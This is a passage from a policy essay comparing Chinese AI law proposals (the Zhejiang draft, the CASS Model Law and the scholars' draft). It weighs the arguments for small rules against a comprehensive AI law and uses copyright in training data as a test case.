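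| Intelligence, or "cognitive maturity" (智) | Accuracy, calibrated confidence, detection of errors, explainability, human takeover | Basic, general, higher, highly controlled |
| Task (事) | Severity and likelihood of harm, number of people affected, whether the effects are reversible | Low, general, high impact |

Sun would give a weak system easier work rather than scrap it. For example, a system that can carry out a long series of actions but cannot reliably tell when something is abnormal may be acceptable for sorting documents but not where people's physical safety depends on it. Sun's own example is medicine, where AI can analyse many scans quickly but may reason poorly about rare and difficult diseases.

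The draft presumes high impact for tasks that affect life and health, liberty, equal opportunity, education, employment, law enforcement or public safety, among others. It bans some uses regardless of their grades. Each assessment applies to a particular version, use and setting, and must be repeated when the system or the task changes.

Sun (2026) set out the theory behind this in *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配*, an essay published three months before the draft. Sun criticised the European Union's AI Act for classifying AI mainly by where people use it and how it affects their rights, arguing that such a law may overregulate immature systems and underregulate highly autonomous ones that work across many fields. The criticism is partly fair, though the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable.

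Measurement is a harder problem for Sun's scheme. According to the essay, nobody can directly verify whether a machine understands anything, so the law has to infer its intelligence from observable performance. The first two dimensions are therefore hard to separate, because assessors would judge both from what the system does. In the interview Sun acknowledged that the team still had to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch.

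The draft is also meant to help companies. Scholars told Caixin that it responds to complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small and medium-sized firms (Yi Tianyi and Shan Yuxiao, 2026, *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界*). Whether it would reduce these burdens depends on which existing requirements the new assessment replaces. A small firm that had to grade every version of its product and still complete the existing filings would be worse off.

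### One powerful model under three drafts

A Chinese company might train a powerful general-purpose model, sell it to the public as a chatbot and let other firms build on it. One of those firms might then make a symptom checker whose bad advice harms a patient.

| | CASS Model Law 1.0 | 2024 scholars' draft | Zhejiang draft 1.0, as Sun describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission? | The model company, before development, if the model is on the negative list | No one, unless another law or regulation requires a licence | Entry requirements rise with the system's grade |
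| Who files? | Providers of unlisted products, within 10 working days of launch | Providers of critical AI, within 7 working days of official notice | Sun describes grading and assessment, not filing |
| Who assesses risk? | Developers during development; providers before and during use | Developers and providers before launch, and every year for critical AI | An assessment for each version, use and setting |
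| Who pays the patient? | A developer or provider that failed in its duties, unless it proves it was not at fault | Mainly the symptom checker's provider; the model company in some cases | Unsettled: the team still has to connect assessments with existing liability rules |

The drafts differ most in when the state first becomes involved. Under the Model Law, officials could stop the company before it trained the model. The scholars' draft would let the company train and launch the model without permission, and the stricter duties would begin once officials identified the model as critical AI.

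The Zhejiang approach gives the most weight to the symptom checker because it presumes that tasks affecting health are high impact. It is harder to apply to the underlying model, because assessors are supposed to judge cognitive maturity against an intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use when it is released. Assessors could grade the chatbot for everyday questions, but they would learn little from this about how the same model would perform in a clinic.

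The patient's claim would also depend on different facts in each draft. Under the Model Law, the patient could sue either company if it had neglected its duties, and that company would then have to prove that it was not at fault. The scholars' draft places most of the liability on the firm that made the symptom checker, which would probably count as critical AI because it affects people's lives. The model company would share liability only if it did nothing when it knew, or should have known, that the firm was using the model illegally. If the model company's own chatbot had given the advice and the model counted as critical AI, the company would have to prove that it was not at fault.

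The model could fall outside the scholars' draft entirely if the company gave it away, because the draft excludes free and open-source AI, even above the critical threshold. Version 1.0 of the Model Law has no such exclusion. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have released open-source models with around a trillion parameters, as Jiang pointed out at the July press conference. The scholars' draft could leave models of this size outside its tier for powerful foundation models, while still covering a firm that sold a symptom checker built on one.

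## Do the small rules make a comprehensive law unnecessary?

Most people in this debate expect China to pass some kind of AI law eventually, but they disagree about when and about how much it should contain. Supporters of small rules argue that AI changes too fast to codify, that its uses differ too much for one scheme, that existing laws are sufficient, and that industry needs room to grow. Only the claim that existing laws are sufficient would make a comprehensive law unnecessary. The other three are reasons to wait or to write a shorter one. Supporters of a comprehensive law reply that scattered rules overlap and leave gaps, that ministry rules rank too low to settle rights and liability, and that China needs a statute to cite abroad.

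### What the legislature's staff proposed

The fullest official case for small rules is a speech that Wang Hongyu, of the Legislative Affairs Commission's research office, gave in Beijing on 11 July 2024. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, summarised it. Wang wanted lawmakers to proceed in phases:

- Apply existing law first, using legal or judicial interpretation for problems such as fair use of copyrighted works in model training.
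- For particular uses, authorise the State Council or local governments to legislate, as China has done for connected cars.
- Where industry urgently needs rules, pass small, fast and flexible legislation or amend existing laws.

A general AI law would then cover only common and basic questions, because risk grades, qualifications and liability differ by use. Wang therefore treated small rules as a step toward that law.

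The speech's authority is hard to judge. Geopolitechs calls Wang the director of the research office, while MLex's *Top Chinese legislative official calls for cautious, phased approach to AI law* (2024) calls him a division chief. Geopolitechs took the speech as the Commission's own view, since officials need approval for such appearances, and predicted that no AI law would pass for at least two to three years. The prediction has held so far. In April 2026 Wang expanded the speech into a journal article, which MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) described as setting new priorities while keeping to the earlier thinking.

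### The case for small rules

The argument from speed is that lawmakers cannot write lasting rules for something they do not yet understand. Yao Xu, who runs a centre on AI governance at Fudan University, said in *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) that a new technology's broader effects may take ten years to become visible. Yao called an all-encompassing law "by no means the best path" and preferred quick changes to existing rules. Yao's main evidence is the European Union, which passed its AI Act early, is still arguing over how to apply it to high-risk uses, and in 2025 proposed looser rules on training data. Wang gave the older example of Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which made a person walk in front of motor vehicles, and blamed it for holding back the British car industry.

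These examples count against a detailed law more than against a short one. At the 2024 Beihang University symposium, Cheng Ying, one of the drafters of the scholars' draft, argued that an AI law should be "coarse rather than fine" and leave cars and medicine to sector legislation. Zheng Zhifeng, another drafter, pointed out that even the Civil Code leaves much out. He suggested that an AI law should omit matters on which there is no consensus, such as property in data, and refer to other laws.

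Small rules can also go out of date. Yao noted that nearly 800 models had completed filing in the almost three years since the generative AI measures appeared, and was still asking whether the filing method needed reform. Waiting also has a drawback. Several experts interviewed by Procuratorate Daily (2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, raised the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to control early on, when its risks are hardest to foresee, and much harder to control once those risks are clear.

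The second premise concerns the variety of AI's uses. In *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024), a critique of the EU's AI Act, Renmin University law professor Ding Xiaodong argues that the Act's four risk levels are unscientific and rigid, and attributes this to the attempt to regulate all AI risk uniformly. Ding would regulate the companies that use AI, or the products that contain it, according to their industry and its existing legal relationships. Developers of the underlying systems would mostly regulate themselves, except on national security and major public safety. Tort law would deal with harm caused by businesses after it occurs, and public authorities would be treated separately.

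Ding's article advises on what Chinese AI legislation should contain and does not argue against having any. Lin Huanmin's *论人工智能立法的基本路径* (2024), a study of the basic approach to AI legislation, also rejects risk management as the default, because risks are hard to assess and classify. Lin still wants an AI Law, with new rights general enough to apply across different uses, and with sandboxes and delegated rules that regulators can adjust. Tort law cannot do much if nobody knows whether the developer or the user of a system should pay, so Ding's plan also depends on clear liability rules, which ministries cannot write on their own.

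Industry leaders make the third argument, that existing laws are enough. They cite the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, according to MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024). These laws do cover a lot. For example, a company that misuses people's faces or voices breaks the Personal Information Protection Law whether or not it uses AI.

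But there are gaps, and officials have acknowledged at least one. When the NPCSC added an AI article to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, its spokesman called the article a "provision of principle" (Huanqiu 2025, *网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容*). It gives an injured person nothing to rely on in court. Zhang Yi, a national political adviser who has submitted AI proposals three years in a row, named accidents involving autonomous vehicles as another gap and asked whether court rulings on cloned voices and AI copyright could serve as general rules (Cao 2026, *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*). Legislators are now dealing with automated cars through the traffic law, which suggests that amendments can fill some gaps without an AI Law. But these have to be amendments to laws, and each needs its own place on the legislative agenda.

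The last premise is that Chinese companies need room to catch up. MLex reported that industry leaders told lawmakers development should come before regulation because of American limits on advanced chips and China's technical lag. Wang agreed that excessive concern for safety could make China lose its competitive position, and repeated the official slogan that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity.

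Zhang Linghan used the same slogan in the symposium to argue for a law with a chapter on promoting the industry and exemptions from liability for companies that comply. Cheng reported that companies could not tell how the assessment of large models relates to ethics review, and that the two partly duplicate each other. Small firms often knew little about the current rules, so treating everyone alike could favour large companies. The small rules therefore burden industry themselves, and a law could reduce that burden. *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (2024), an article on how China should position AI legislation, blames part of the burden on regulating AI as online content. It favours small, quick steps over a single uniform law, but those steps include repealing rules that hold AI back.

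### The case for a comprehensive law

Wang Yi, an editor and legal scholar at CASS, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that China's AI provisions lack a common purpose, leaving some matters with no regulator and others with several. The paper proposes a dedicated law aimed at building public trust, on the theory that trust can reconcile efficiency, safety and innovation. A regulator could not use that theory to decide what to do when a safety test delays a useful product, so the paper's criticism of scattered rules is more convincing than its proposed law.

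The best evidence for overlap is what companies told Cheng. At the symposium, Zhou Hui of CASS made a related complaint that too many agencies regulate AI at once, a problem described in Chinese as "nine dragons governing the water". For example, MLex reports that companies file information on their algorithms with the national internet regulator and details of their models with local ones.

However, the CAC and its partner agencies could merge their own rules and create one assessment without a comprehensive law. A new law could make things worse if it added duties without removing the old ones. Legislators would also have to choose a remedy, and the CASS draft and the scholars' draft disagree on whether China needs a single AI authority.

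The argument from legal rank is stronger. Zhou said in 2024 that the existing AI rules rank too low and are limited in both scope and methods. Low rank has three practical effects:

- An agency can only regulate within its own remit. Han Xuzhi, another of the symposium's authors, explained that the CAC's rules cover AI services and leave out products such as surgical robots because of the limits on the CAC's functions.
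- A ministry cannot change the basic civil system or cut people's rights on its own authority.
- Courts give ministry rules less force. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted by Procuratorate Daily, said that in copyright disputes judges can use such a rule when they reason about a company's duty of care, but not as the direct legal basis for finding infringement.

Only a body with the power to change civil liability can settle the debate over AI liability, and the CAC lacks that power. Cheng thought current rules put too much responsibility on service providers, who often have little control over the underlying model. He wanted a safe harbour, under which a provider avoids liability if it removes unlawful material after a complaint. Pan Jingui, a law professor in Chongqing, told Procuratorate Daily that the traditional safe harbour does not fit generative AI well, because developers shape the output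 when they choose the data and design the model.

The small rules' low legal rank is a reason to adopt higher-ranking rules, but those could still be narrow. Lü Hongbing, a political adviser and senior figure in the national lawyers' association, proposed such a rule in March 2025. In an interview for Global Times' *It's imperative to ramp up generative AI legislation to support tech innovation* (2025), Lü called for a "small, fast, and agile" administrative regulation on generative AI alone. The State Council would issue it, so it would rank above the 2023 measures and bind every ministry. It would be broad for a small rule, because Lü wanted it to set out the rights and duties of developers, providers, users, regulators and the public, and to build socialist core values into the whole field.

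The third argument is about China's influence abroad. Zhang's 2024 article presented an AI law as part of a competition between countries over rules as well as technology. Officials share this ambition. MLex reported that Wang Hongyu, despite his caution, said the design of China's system should lead international rule-making.

The argument that a single law would give China more influence over foreign AI rules is the weakest of the three. Yao observed that many countries copied the EU's data protection regulation, and that by the time their versions took effect, the EU had begun to see problems in the original. Yao doubts that countries will copy AI laws so readily. China can also explain its present approach abroad without a statute. Zhang's *Progressive AI regulation* did this, and called China's experience a reference point for global governance. A single law would be easier to cite and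 translate, but it is unclear whether foreign governments would be more likely to follow it.

People kept calling for a law after the State Council dropped the named bill from its 2025 plan. Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice-president of Zhang's university, published his call for one in Legal Daily that December. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) said his call had revived the debate. Shi asked for legislation to promote AI's "healthy development", a broad phrase that the plan also used.

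### Positions in between

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, gives the clearest account of a sequence. In a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, he said China should first legislate field by field and write a unified AI law when the conditions were ripe. Sector rules can be more precise, in his view, while a law that tries to cover everything may end up as empty principles. Court cases and local experiments would meanwhile supply material for the later law. Zhi named three conditions:

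1. Lawmakers understand how AI itself develops.
2. They know enough about its uses and about industry practice to decide what to regulate and how strictly.
3. They have a firm grasp of the existing rules and how regulators apply them.

All three are sensible, but Zhi gave no test for when lawmakers have met them. Because the technology keeps changing, an opponent of the law could always say they were unmet. Zhi's agenda for the next three to five years also includes clarifying liability, settling property rights in data, and raising the rules on filing and safety assessment to a higher legal rank. Much of that needs action by the NPCSC or the State Council, so even the sectoral phase cannot rely on ministry rules alone.

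Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University's law school, proposed a framework law in the same interview. One part would identify the social values and interests that everyone in the industry must take into account. The other would set out who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. The law would go out of date slowly because it would assign decisions rather than fix their outcomes. It would also help with the "nine dragons" problem, although it would not settle whom a patient harmed by a medical chatbot should sue.

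The same difficulty affects the statute of general provisions proposed by Zhang (2024), who wanted a law that promoted development, put people first and could be completed gradually. China built its Civil Code in a similar way, passing the general provisions in 2017 and the full code in 2020. Starting with general provisions meets the objection that AI changes too fast, because later rules can supply the details. But under the argument from legal rank, some of those details, especially on liability and copyright, should be in a law. A short statute could include a few articles on them and leave the rest for later, but those articles would probably be the most disputed.

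Zhang's view has changed in emphasis since 2024 but not much in substance. In the 2024 article, Zhang pressed for a statute but also asked for gradual progress. In April 2026, in *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang praised the piecemeal method and suggested that good governance may depend less on a "unified grand design". Zhang still ends the article by calling the current rules a transition towards "a more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework". Zhang no longer presses for a statute soon, at least in this article, which was meant to explain China's approach to foreign readers.

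Officials do not treat small rules and a comprehensive law as alternatives either. At a press conference in May 2026, Vice Justice Minister Wu Zeng praised small, fast and flexible lawmaking for its quick response and promised faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, as Huanqiu (2026) reported in *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. The small instruments Wu listed included a food safety amendment and State Council regulations on supplies for cruise ships and on foreign-related intellectual property disputes. All of them rank above the CAC's AI rules, so the Justice Ministry does not use "small" only for low-ranking rules.

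The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing and form. The companies that consider existing laws sufficient come closest to opposing a law outright. Yao opposes a "super-law" that covers everything, but hardly anyone in the debate is asking for one.

### A test: copyright in training data

A good test of both sides is the question of whether a company may train a model on copyrighted works without permission, because it is specific, commercially important and unsettled. Some Chinese publishers now print a warning in their books that forbids AI training. Developers, on the other hand, complain that copyright restricts them too much. Cheng said at the symposium that Chinese companies mostly trained on foreign open-source datasets because copyright made it hard to assemble good Chinese material, such as the CNKI database of academic papers.

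The generative AI measures require providers not to infringe intellectual property rights when they train models, but leave open whether training is itself an infringement. The CAC could not have settled the matter in the developers' favour, because an exception takes a right away from authors, which a ministry cannot do by itself. The Copyright Law lists the uses that need neither permission nor payment, and the list ends with other cases provided for in "laws and administrative regulations", which do not include ministry rules.

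That leaves four routes:

| Route | What it could do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial interpretation by the Supreme People's Court | Tell all courts how to apply the Copyright Law's existing terms to training | Whether there should be a new exception, since the court must keep to the law's original meaning |
| State Council regulation | Add training to the list of free uses | How courts judge harm to authors, which the Copyright Law still requires them to consider |
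| Copyright Law amendment | Create a free exception, require payment or require permission | Little, if the drafting is clear |
| The scholars' draft, if enacted | Allow training without permission or payment, on conditions | What counts as "unreasonable" harm, and how to label millions of sources |

Wang Hongyu preferred the first route in 2024. That route needs no vote in the legislature, but it has not been quick. In May 2026 the top court was still placing rules for AI cases on its agenda, according to MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026). The court could reduce the uncertainty by deciding, for example, whether the temporary copies made during training count as reproduction. It would have a weaker legal basis for announcing a general right to train.

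By this test, both sides are partly wrong. Ministry rules cannot solve the problem, however quickly the CAC writes them. A comprehensive AI Law could, but so could one new article in the Copyright Law or a short State Council regulation like the one Lü proposed. Amending the Copyright Law would be a narrow change but might not be fast, since the last revision took about nine years, from 2011 to 2020.

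Part of the delay comes from a disagreement that better drafting cannot resolve, over whether developers should pay to use copyrighted works. The scholars' draft would let developers use them for free. Lü thought asking permission for every dataset was impractical but wanted developers to pay royalties for commercial use. Zhou said at the symposium that an AI law should provide for both fair use, which is free, and statutory licences, under which the user pays but needs no permission. Whoever writes the rule will have to decide which works fall under each.
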